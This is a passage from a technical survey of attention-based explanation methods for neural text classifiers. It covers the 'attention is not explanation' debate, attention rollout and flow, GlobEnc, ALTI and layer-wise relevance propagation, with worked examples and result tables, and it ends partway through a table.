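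They then replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that computes each word's vector from that word alone. The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Both models used the same kind of attention, which suggests that the correlation was lower with the BiLSTM because it mixes information between words.

Jain and Wallace concede that neither gradients nor leave-one-out effects are a ground truth for importance, and that a long tail of irrelevant words can lower τ. But such noise should also have lowered the correlations for the simple encoder and reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects. On average, those two measures agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

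Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached the same diagnosis by a different method, removing attended vectors until the model changed its decision. Models with recurrent encoders changed their decision only after a large share of the vectors had been removed. Models whose encoders mixed only neighbouring words changed it sooner, and models with no encoder sooner still. In the models with no encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. None of these models was a transformer, but BERT mixes information across the whole text in every layer, so this premise is no safer for BERT.

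### Whether a large weight has a large effect

Serrano and Smith tested this premise in isolation by keeping the encoder's output fixed. They set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran only the classification layer. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, erasing the largest leaves 0.6 and 0.4. The test therefore measures the effect of a vector, regardless of which words that vector contains information about.

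They trained classifiers on one topic dataset and three review datasets, each with five or ten classes. Their main model is recurrent, and its last attention layer weights whole sentences. They compared erasing the top-weighted sentence with erasing a random one. The top sentence usually had the larger effect, which supports the premise. But in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither erasure changed the decision, even though most texts had ten or fewer sentences.

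Redundancy may explain much of that, as with *excellent* and *superb*, so a small effect from a single erasure is weak evidence against attention.

Serrano and Smith erased vectors in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed. They ranked the vectors once by attention weight and once by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. A better ranking needs fewer erasures. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Ranking by attention usually took fewer erasures than a random order, so the weights carry some information about importance, but better rankings of the same vectors were available.

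### Whether other weights would change the prediction

Jain and Wallace kept a trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. First they shuffled the weights at random, 100 times for each text, and the output often barely changed. Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model had put most weight on *waste*. The search moved it to *was* without changing the prediction.

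For example, suppose that a recurrent encoder has spread evidence of negative sentiment across three positions. On their own, the vectors at these positions would give logits of −4.2, −4.0 and −3.9 for "positive". Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a logit of −4.15 and a probability of 0.016. Reversing the order of the weights gives −3.94 and 0.019. The two attention maps highlight different words, but the prediction barely changes.

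Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as hospital records where the classifier had detected diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words identify diabetic patients with high precision, so the model has no substitute for those words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to this experiment on two grounds. First, the parts of the model that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, do not belong to any model that training would produce. Second, finding another explanation does not make the original one false, since attention may offer one of several explanations.

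"Attention is not not Explanation" reports four tests, all on BiLSTMs. One replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights during training. On business and world news, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights added almost nothing there and shuffling them could prove little. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrained the model from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies when no one is trying to change it. The weights varied little on short film-review sentences but a good deal on records of patients without diabetes.

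For the third test, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending elsewhere. They succeeded, but the attention differed less than the text-by-text search had suggested it could. On IMDB reviews, one such model's output differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, and the distance between their attention distributions was 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

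The fourth test used attention weights in a simpler network that scores each word without context. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with weights from the original BiLSTM, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend elsewhere. The original weights were therefore higher on words that are informative about sentiment. This does not establish that the BiLSTM's prediction depended on those words, because the test measures how useful they are to a different model.

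Both sides can be right, because they defend different claims. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that attention weights are not arbitrary and that alternative weights do not rule them out as an explanation. They also agree that the alternatives are a reason for caution for anyone who wants the one faithful explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites this reply to support its attention scores over the sentences of a court case. But the reply only removes an objection, so evidence that a given attention map is faithful has to come from tests on that model.

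Mylonas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output when a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions, which is 64 in BERT-base. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, reject the formal arguments against attention as an explanation of transformers. They calculate what they call efficient attention, the part of the attention matrix that has an effect, and report that it provides minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for the output on tasks that need context. However, they defend a quantity derived from the weights, while most attention maps show the weights themselves.

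The negative results may also depend on the task. Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that attention over a single text works like a gate that scales each vector, whereas attention over a pair of texts also depends on the other text. They expect the negative results to be specific to single texts. Their proof covers a single attention layer on top of an encoder, but in BERT the [CLS] query depends on the rest of the text even when the input is a single text.

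### Why start from attention

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) observed that people in this debate usually wanted to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction. The implied user was a developer who needs a faithful explanation. Saliency methods, which score input words by gradients, backward propagation or removal, were designed for that goal. They typically cover the whole path from the input vectors to the output, while attention weights describe one point along it, where the vectors have already mixed.

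Convenience is a weak argument for using attention weights as token scores, because a gradient takes only one line of code in common software and one backward pass through the model. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them directly.

They do not endorse a particular saliency method, and they accept that a list of word scores explains a deep network only in a narrow sense. Attention can also serve other purposes. In one experiment they cite, people finished a task faster with highlights from attention that researchers had trained for the purpose. Their argument therefore depends on the goal they assume, which is the one most attribution maps are presented as serving.

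### Adding the value vectors

Attention weights leave out, among other things, the length of the vectors they multiply. Kobayashi and colleagues account for it by replacing the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, where $f(x_j)=(x_jW^V+b^V)W^O$. A large weight on a near-zero vector then produces a low score.

This correction matters most for special tokens. Earlier researchers had suggested that BERT's heads attend to [SEP] when they have nothing useful to collect, and the short vectors at [SEP] fit that explanation. For ordinary words, weight and vector length were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.06), so the lengths do not systematically offset the weights. But common words tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones, which the weights alone do not show.

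Length ignores direction, and long vectors can cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each term points along the head's output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cos\bigl(o_i,f(x_j)\bigr)$$

These contribution weights add up to 1, and a negative value means that the token pushes against the output. Here is a case with vectors of two numbers:

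| Token | Attention weight | $f(x_j)$ | Weighted vector | Its length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.3 | (0, 4) | (0, 1.2) | 1.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | (−0.4, −2.4) | (−0.2, −1.2) | 1.22 | −0.25 |

The weighted vectors add up to (0.8, 0). Attention weight and vector length both rank C first and A last. But B and C cancel in the second coordinate, so the output comes from A, and C slightly reduces it.

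Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested contribution weights on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Removing the tokens ranked highest by contribution weight hurt prediction more than removing those ranked highest by length-weighted attention at every removal rate, and raw attention did worst. The main test excluded attention sinks, which are tokens that receive heavy attention but carry little meaning.

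These models generate text, so the result may not hold for encoders that classify text. The formula also measures a token's contribution to the output of a single attention layer. A token can contribute heavily to a direction that later layers don't use, and the vector at its position may still contain information from other words.

### Moving attention and watching the output

If attention weights drive a model's behaviour, changing them should change that behaviour. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax, in every layer and head. They had reason to think that these tokens help a model keep track of context. Unlike Jain and Wallace, they let the altered attention propagate through the whole model, and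 they confirmed that the average weight on these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent.

GPT-2 and the smallest LLaMA model showed no significant improvement. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at long ones roughly cancelled out. A larger LLaMA model got worse, but this result comes from only two runs. But inserting new commas at clause boundaries helped some of the models. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive.

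That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. They confirmed the shift only between tokens five positions apart, but the null results matter most at distances of 40 to 90. The shift was also small in absolute terms, from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in one model. They moved attention only towards function words, in models that were not classifiers, so the result shows little about words such as *dull*.

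### Training a network to read attention

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) presents ExpNet, which learns how to turn attention weights into token scores instead of using a fixed rule. For each token, ExpNet takes the attention weights from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads of a fine-tuned BERT's last layer, 24 numbers in all. A small network with 16 hidden units uses them to estimate the probability that a person would mark the token as a reason for the label. Mihaila trained it on rationales from two tasks and tested it on a third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training rationales for two of the three tasks, while people marked all the test texts.

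The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of marked tokens that are correct) and recall (the share of correct tokens that the method marks).

| Method | Film-review sentiment | Grammaticality | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| LRP | 0.339 | 0.355 | 0.372 |
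| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet did best on all three tasks. On grammaticality, random marking beat every method except ExpNet, so those results are weak evidence of how the older methods compare.

Mihaila chose agreement with rationales as the goal because of the problems with removal tests. The comparison therefore measures plausibility, and it favours the only method that learned from rationales. One variant shows how plausibility can differ from faithfulness. It used only the weights from each token to [CLS], and on hate speech it scored 0.503, better than the full ExpNet. Only the [CLS] row of the last layer affects the logit, so changing those weights for any other token would not change any prediction.

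## Attention rollout and attention flow

Using raw attention from the last layer as an explanation assumes that the vector at each position still represents the word there. This assumption becomes less accurate the more the earlier layers mix information from different words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in pre-trained BERT-base. For each vector inside the model, they computed the gradient with respect to every input token and converted the lengths of these gradients into shares that add up to 1. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at about 30 per cent of positions.

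However, the words can still be recovered with a linear map. Brunner and colleagues trained one from last-layer vectors back to input vectors, and it picked out the right token from the sentence 93 per cent of the time. The last-layer vector for *dull* can therefore be identified as *dull* even though most of its content comes from the rest of the sentence. To turn attention in a deep layer into scores for input tokens, a method has to trace that content back through the layers below.

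### Multiplying the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of doing this that use only the attention weights. Both start with the residual connection. If $W$ is a layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads, and $V$ holds the incoming vectors, they approximate the layer's output as $V+WV=(W+I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rows of $W+I$ add up to 2, so they halve it:

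$$A=0.5W+0.5I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices through all $L$ layers,

$$R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

and the [CLS] row of $R$ gives the token scores. Each entry of $R$ is a sum over paths. A path starts at a position in the top layer, moves down one layer at a time and ends at an input token. Its weight is the product of the weights along the way. An eight-token review in a 12-layer model has $8^{11}$, or about 8.6 billion, paths from [CLS] to each input token, and matrix multiplication adds them up without listing them.

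Here is an example with two layers and the tokens [CLS], *good* and *film*. Some attention weights are zero to keep the arithmetic short, although a real softmax gives every token some weight.

| Attention from | Raw weights $W$ | With the residual, $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Layer 1, *good* | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1, *film* | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.25, 0.75) |
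| Layer 2, [CLS] | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |

Raw attention in layer 2 puts *film* first, with 0.6 against 0.2 for *good*. Rollout uses the layer 2 row to weight the three rows of layer 1:

$$0.6\,(0.6,0.3,0.1)+0.1\,(0,1,0)+0.3\,(0,0.25,0.75)=(0.36,\,0.355,\,0.285)$$

*Good* now scores higher than *film*, because the vectors at [CLS] and *film* both took in content from *good* in layer 1. [CLS] has the highest score, and all of it comes from the path that stays at its own position.

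### Attention as a flow through pipes

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the entries of $A$ as the capacities of pipes. Whatever flows into a junction must flow out of it. A token's score is the maximum flow between it and the final [CLS] vector. The weight of a path is the smallest capacity along it instead of the product of the capacities. Paths that share a pipe also share its capacity, so finding the total flow generally requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

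With only two layers, no two paths between the same endpoints share a pipe, so the flows can be added by hand. *Good* gets 0.3 through [CLS], 0.1 through its own position and 0.25 through *film*, for a total of 0.65. *Film* gets 0.1 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.4, and [CLS] gets 0.6. These scores add up to more than 1 because each token's flow is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available.

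For a model with $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the cost of rollout as $O(dn^2)$ and that of flow as $O(d^2n^4)$. The rollout figure fits computing a single row, such as [CLS]. Standard multiplication of the full matrices takes on the order of $n^3$ steps per layer. Doubling the length of a text multiplies $n^2$ by 4 but $n^4$ by 16, which makes flow impractical for long documents. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) suggests shrinking the network by skipping or averaging layers, or by merging tokens such as the pieces of one word. This saves time but makes the result less exact.

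Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flows within a layer are Shapley values, whereas attention weights and leave-one-out effects are not, except in a degenerate case. Shapley values, from game theory, divide a group's payoff among its members by averaging what each member adds over all the orders in which they could join. Metzger and colleagues reject the proof because it assumes that tokens in the same layer do not compete for capacity. Suppose that two tokens each have a pipe of capacity 0.5 into a junction whose only outlet also has capacity 0.5. Each token alone can send 0.5, but together they can still send only 0.5. Each token's Shapley value is therefore 0.25, while its separate maximum flow is 0.5.

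Metzger and colleagues restore the property by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate flows, and they acknowledge that this makes the result trivial. Under either definition, the payoff is an amount of attention, so dividing it fairly does not show how much each token contributed to the logit.

### The first tests

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer, with six layers and eight heads, to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on *key*, not *cabinets*. The model was right 96 per cent of the time. They compared each method's scores with input gradients and with blank-out scores, which are the leave-one-out effects of replacing one token at a time with [UNK]. The figures are average rank correlations over 2,000 test sentences.

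| Method | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agreed with blank-out much better than raw attention did. But raw attention from the first layer, where the vectors had not yet mixed, scored 0.69, almost as high as rollout or flow. This supports the diagnosis that mixing makes raw attention a worse explanation in deeper layers.

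In one sentence that the model got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. Making that noun singular flipped the model's decision, so the high-scoring word did affect the decision. This is a single example, but unlike most illustrations of attention maps, it includes an intervention.

The results did not carry over to a sentiment classifier. For 100 texts and a DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, a dataset of film-review snippets, the last-layer correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation across texts, which was about 0.2. Abnar and Zuidema call the correlations very low and urge caution because rollout and flow rest on many simplifying assumptions.

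### Half attention, half residual

The 0.5 in the formula is one of these assumptions. It implies that 48.6 per cent of each new vector in BERT-base comes from other tokens, but Kobayashi and colleagues measured 18.8 per cent in 2021. The share ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent across tokens and layers, so no single constant would be right for all of them. It also differed between models, averaging 37 per cent in the smallest BERT and 15 per cent in BERT-large.

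The error grows with depth. If every layer had the average share, rollout's assumption would give the path that stays at one token's position through all 12 layers a weight of $0.514^{12}$, or about 0.0003. The measured share would give it a weight of $0.812^{12}$, or about 0.08. This is much closer to the 10.7 per cent that Brunner and colleagues found with gradients, although the two methods measure different things.

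The scores in the example also depend on the constant. If attention gets a weight of 0.2 and the residual 0.8, rollout gives (0.706, 0.153, 0.142). *Good* still scores higher than *film*, but its lead falls from 0.070 to 0.011.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, tested this assumption and several others by changing the matrices that rollout multiplies. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2, the sentence-pair dataset MNLI and the hate-speech dataset HateXplain. They judged the results by their rank correlation with gradient × input, which multiplies each input vector by the gradient of the correct class's score and takes the length of the result. The table gives the average correlations.

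| Matrices multiplied | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed residual (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, fixed residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Same, with the first LayerNorm | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Same, with both LayerNorms (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

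Replacing the fixed residual with a measured one raised the correlation on every dataset, whether the matrices contained weights or vector lengths. Standard rollout did even worse on some other models, with correlations of −0.48 for BERT-large on MNLI and −0.37 for ELECTRA, another encoder, on SST-2. A negative value means that rollout tended to rank the tokens in the opposite order to the gradients.

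The table shows only which changes bring rollout closer to one gradient method. A removal test is needed to show whether those changes also make rollout more faithful.

### Heads, values, feed-forward layers and signs

Rollout averages the heads and ignores the value vectors, and the errors from these two simplifications can compound. Suppose one head puts all of the [CLS] token's attention on *good* and produces a vector of length 5, while another puts it all on [SEP] and produces a vector of length 0.1. Averaging the weights gives *good* and [SEP] 0.5 each, although almost everything the layer adds comes from *good*. The mismatch Kobayashi and colleagues found for [SEP] also holds, more weakly, for [CLS], commas and full stops.

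In the GlobEnc experiments, switching from weights to vector lengths with the fixed residual raised the correlation on SST-2 from −0.24 to 0.48. This switch brought in the value vectors, but it also changed how the heads were combined, because Modarressi and colleagues add the heads' vectors before measuring the length of the sum. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from each change.

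Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity, but they also describe rollout for a single head, which multiplies that head's matrix by the averaged rollout of the layers below. The heads in the lower layers have to stay averaged because each layer combines its heads' outputs before passing them on.

Ignoring the value vectors causes another problem in texts of more than 65 tokens. Brunner and colleagues proved that, for heads of BERT-base's size, different attention weights can then give exactly the same output. Swapping one set of these weights for another would leave the logit unchanged but could change the rollout scores. Abnar and Zuidema suggest using Brunner and colleagues' effective attention instead, which removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output.

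Rollout also skips the feed-forward layer, which holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters and can strengthen one token's contribution to a mixed vector while weakening another's. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi and colleagues split each vector into the parts that came from different tokens and followed those parts through the layer. They compared the ranking of all token-to-token contributions before and after each step. On a scale where 0 means no change in the ranking, the feed-forward step changed it by 0.21 on average in BERT-base, and the LayerNorm after it by 0.27. The changes were largest in certain layers, including the ninth to eleventh for the feed-forward step. The residual connection and LayerNorm partly cancelled the feed-forward step's effect, so omitting that step alone may do less harm than the size of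 its effect suggests.

Including only one of the two LayerNorms can give worse results than including neither. On SST-2, adding the first LayerNorm to the vector lengths cut the correlation from 0.73 to −0.21, and adding the second as well raised it to 0.77. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two LayerNorms have extreme weights that work in opposite directions, and they suspect that these partly cancel out when both are present.

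Attention weights are never negative, so neither are their products. If the vector from *not* pushes the [CLS] vector away from "negative", rollout can show that *not* contributed, but not in which direction. Flow has the same limitation, as does any method that measures vector lengths.

### Why the rows grow alike

Multiplying many attention matrices tends to erase the differences between rows, even if each matrix describes its layer well. For example, if every layer has the raw rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) for two tokens, both tokens attend mostly to the first. With the residual connection included, the rows become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7).

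| Layers multiplied | Row of the first token | Row of the second token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.84, 0.16) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 12 | (0.751, 0.249) | (0.748, 0.252) |

After 12 layers, it hardly matters which token's row the user takes. Each new row is a weighted average of the rows from the layer below, and weighted averages of the same rows cannot be further apart than the two most distant of those rows.

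Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analyse this with the Dobrushin coefficient $\kappa$. To calculate it, add up the absolute differences between two rows, halve the sum and take the largest value over all pairs. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some pair has no overlap. In the example it falls from 0.6 after one layer to 0.36 after two and 0.002 after twelve. For rollout in general,

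$$\kappa(R)\le\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1+\kappa(W_\ell)}{2}$$

Softmax makes every attention weight positive, so each $\kappa(W_\ell)$ is below 1 and so is every factor. If all the $\kappa(W_\ell)$ stay below some fixed number less than 1, the bound shrinks to 0 as layers are added. Otherwise, the factors could approach 1 so quickly that their product does not tend to 0, and the bound would not prove that the rows converge.

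Biccari and colleagues then measured the coefficient in trained transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables. It was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while prediction accuracy barely changed. These models process tables of numbers and have no [CLS] token, and the coefficients are for rollout matrices averaged over many people, whose rows can be more alike than those of any one person's matrix. The figures therefore do not apply directly to a text classifier, although the inequality does.

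If the rows of a text classifier's rollout matrix converge, the [CLS] row shows which tokens received attention throughout the network, with nothing specific to [CLS]. The scores can still be uneven. In the example, the first token ends up with three-quarters of the total. In BERT, the highest scores could go to separators and punctuation, which receive large weights in many heads.

Published maps fit this account. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollout maps for two texts in BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and three text-generating models. The scores are concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps of the two texts are hard to tell apart. Two texts are a small sample, and these are general language models, not fine-tuned classifiers. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) also predicts that rollout will work poorly in deep models with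 long inputs, based on theoretical work on text-generating models.

Even when rollout converges, it still depends on what the model has learned. In Biccari and colleagues' experiments, the common row was much further from uniform in trained models than in randomly initialised ones. Its six highest-ranked variables overlapped by 50 to 78 per cent with those of a gradient-based method, but the full rankings were almost uncorrelated. Biccari and colleagues treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads, and explicitly not as a faithful attribution.

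The fixed residual probably makes the problem worse in BERT. If attention in the two-token example gets a weight of 0.19, close to the measured share, the coefficient after 12 layers is 0.14 instead of 0.002. Matrices that mix the tokens less also preserve more of the difference between rows.

### Better matrices, same multiplication

GlobEnc and ALTI both multiply across layers as rollout does, but they replace the attention weights with better estimates of what each token contributes to a layer. GlobEnc uses the length of the vector that each token contributes to the layer's output. It includes the residual and both LayerNorms but leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward layer. Multiplying across layers helps GlobEnc. On SST-2, the product of all its layers' matrices had a correlation of 0.77 with gradient × input, compared with 0.41 for the last layer's matrix alone.

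Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) because length ignores direction and a few dimensions with extreme values can dominate it. They write the output $y_i$ of the attention block as a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each token, plus a constant. They then measure how close each vector comes to the output:

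$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\bigr)}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Multiplying the layers' matrices of $c_{ij}$ together gives the token scores.

The three vectors in the earlier table of contribution weights, (1, 0) for A, (0, 1.2) for B and (−0.2, −1.2) for C, add up to an output of (0.8, 0). The output has a size of 0.8 and A is 0.2 away from it, so A gets 0.6 before normalisation. B is 2.0 away and C is 2.2 away, so both get 0. ALTI therefore gives the whole contribution to A, whereas ranking by length puts C first. However, C points slightly against the output, and ALTI gives it a contribution of zero rather than a negative one.

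Ferrando and colleagues compared the methods on fine-tuned BERT classifiers by comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better), averaged over several removal rates. Integrated gradients, one of the methods compared, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Method | SST-2, compr. | SST-2, suff. | IMDB, compr. | IMDB, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
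| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 |
| Gradient × input | 0.199 | 0.080 | 0.197 | 0.056 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

Rollout came last on both datasets. GlobEnc improved on it considerably but did worse than gradient × input on three of the four measures, although it correlated highly with that method. ALTI did best throughout, and also had the highest comprehensiveness on a dataset of business reviews and with RoBERTa and DistilBERT on SST-2.

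In another experiment by Ferrando and colleagues, most of ALTI's gain over vector lengths came from taking direction into account. Multiplying matrices of vector lengths in the same way gave a comprehensiveness of 0.134 with BERT on SST-2. Replacing the lengths with the straight-line distance to the output raised it to 0.300, and using the sum of absolute differences as the distance raised it to 0.317.

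They also compared explanations across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. ALTI's top-ranked tokens agreed more from model to model than those of the gradient methods. This is reassuring given the removal results but would mean little on its own, because a method that always highlighted the same tokens, whatever the model, would score perfectly on this comparison.

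As in other removal tests, removing tokens can produce inputs unfamiliar to the model, which may distort the results. ALTI also leaves out the feed-forward layer. Like rollout, it stops at the final [CLS] vector, before the classification layer, so each method gives the same map for every class.

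## Layer-wise relevance propagation through a transformer

Unlike rollout and ALTI, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit of one class. It divides this number among the neurons that produced it (a neuron here is one entry of one vector), divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer below, and continues down to the input tokens. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers. Later researchers had to add rules for attention and LayerNorm, and they chose different rules. For the same prediction, a token's score can be positive under one set of rules and negative under another.

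### The epsilon rule and conservation

A neuron in a linear layer has the value

$$z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j$$

where $x_i$ are the inputs, $w_{ij}$ the weights and $b_j$ the bias. Suppose that the neuron has already received relevance $R_j$ from the layer above. Input $i$ contributed $x_iw_{ij}$ to the neuron's value, so it gets the fraction $x_iw_{ij}/z_j$ of the neuron's relevance. An input usually feeds many neurons, and its own relevance is the total it gets from all of them:

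$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

This is the epsilon rule. The small positive constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero.

For example, if two inputs contribute 6 and −4 to a neuron without a bias, the neuron's value is 2. If its relevance is also 2, the inputs get relevances of 6 and −4. With a bias of 1, the value would be 3. If the relevance were also 3, the inputs would again get 6 and −4, and the bias would get the remaining 1.

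When contributions almost cancel, their relevance scores can become very large. If the contributions are 6 and −5.99, their sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 is split into 600 and −599. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 reduces these scores to about 54.545 and −54.455, but they add up to 0.09 instead of 1, so most of the relevance is lost.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives the epsilon rule from a Taylor expansion, which replaces a layer with a linear approximation around a chosen point. The constant term belongs to no input and absorbs relevance as a bias does. The choice of point makes no difference for a linear layer, but for softmax and LayerNorm it determines how much relevance reaches the inputs.

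An activation function acts on one neuron at a time, so all the relevance passes to its single input. A residual connection adds two vectors, and the epsilon rule applies to each entry of the sum, with both weights equal to 1.

If no relevance goes to biases or to $\varepsilon$, the total stays the same from the output down to the input:

$$f(x)=\sum_i R_i^{(L)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(0)}$$

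A token's score is the sum of the relevance of all the entries in its input vector (768 in BERT-base). Layer-wise relevance propagation conserves total relevance from layer to layer, so the token scores add up to the logit.

Real models have biases, so the token scores add up only approximately to the logit. *Playing the network backward* (2026) therefore defines conservation "up to the share absorbed by biases and stabilizers". Bach and colleagues counted each bias as an extra neuron, which keeps the total equal to the logit but assigns part of it to biases instead of tokens. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest testing LRP software by setting every bias in the model to zero and checking that the token scores add up exactly to the logit.

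Conservation puts the scores in units of the logit. It is otherwise a weak requirement, since a method that gave the whole logit to the full stop would satisfy it. Sarpong and Commey point out that some LRP rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. This cannot happen in a purely linear model, where, as You and colleagues note, the epsilon rule gives each feature exactly the change in output that would follow from setting it to zero. Several parts of a transformer are nonlinear.

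### Where gradient × input loses relevance

In a network of linear layers without biases and ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), gradient × input gives the same scores as the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=0$. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used this connection to find where a transformer breaks conservation. As a relevance rule, gradient × input passes a fraction of the relevance of each output $y_j$ of a component to each input $x_i$. The fraction is the slope of $y_j$ with respect to $x_i$, multiplied by $x_i/y_j$. Ali and colleagues compared the total relevance at each component's outputs with the total at its inputs, and found that the attention head and LayerNorm changed it.

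In a small example of an attention head, [CLS] collects information from three tokens, and the result goes straight to the logit, with no residual connection, LayerNorm or feed-forward layer in between. Each token's match is the scaled dot product of the [CLS] query and the token's key, before the softmax. Its value contribution is the logit it would produce if it had all the attention.

| Token | Match | Attention weight | Value contribution | Weight × value |
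|---|---|---|---|---|
| *not* | 0.69 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.00 |
| comma | 1.95 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| *film* | 0 | 0.1 | −2 | −0.20 |

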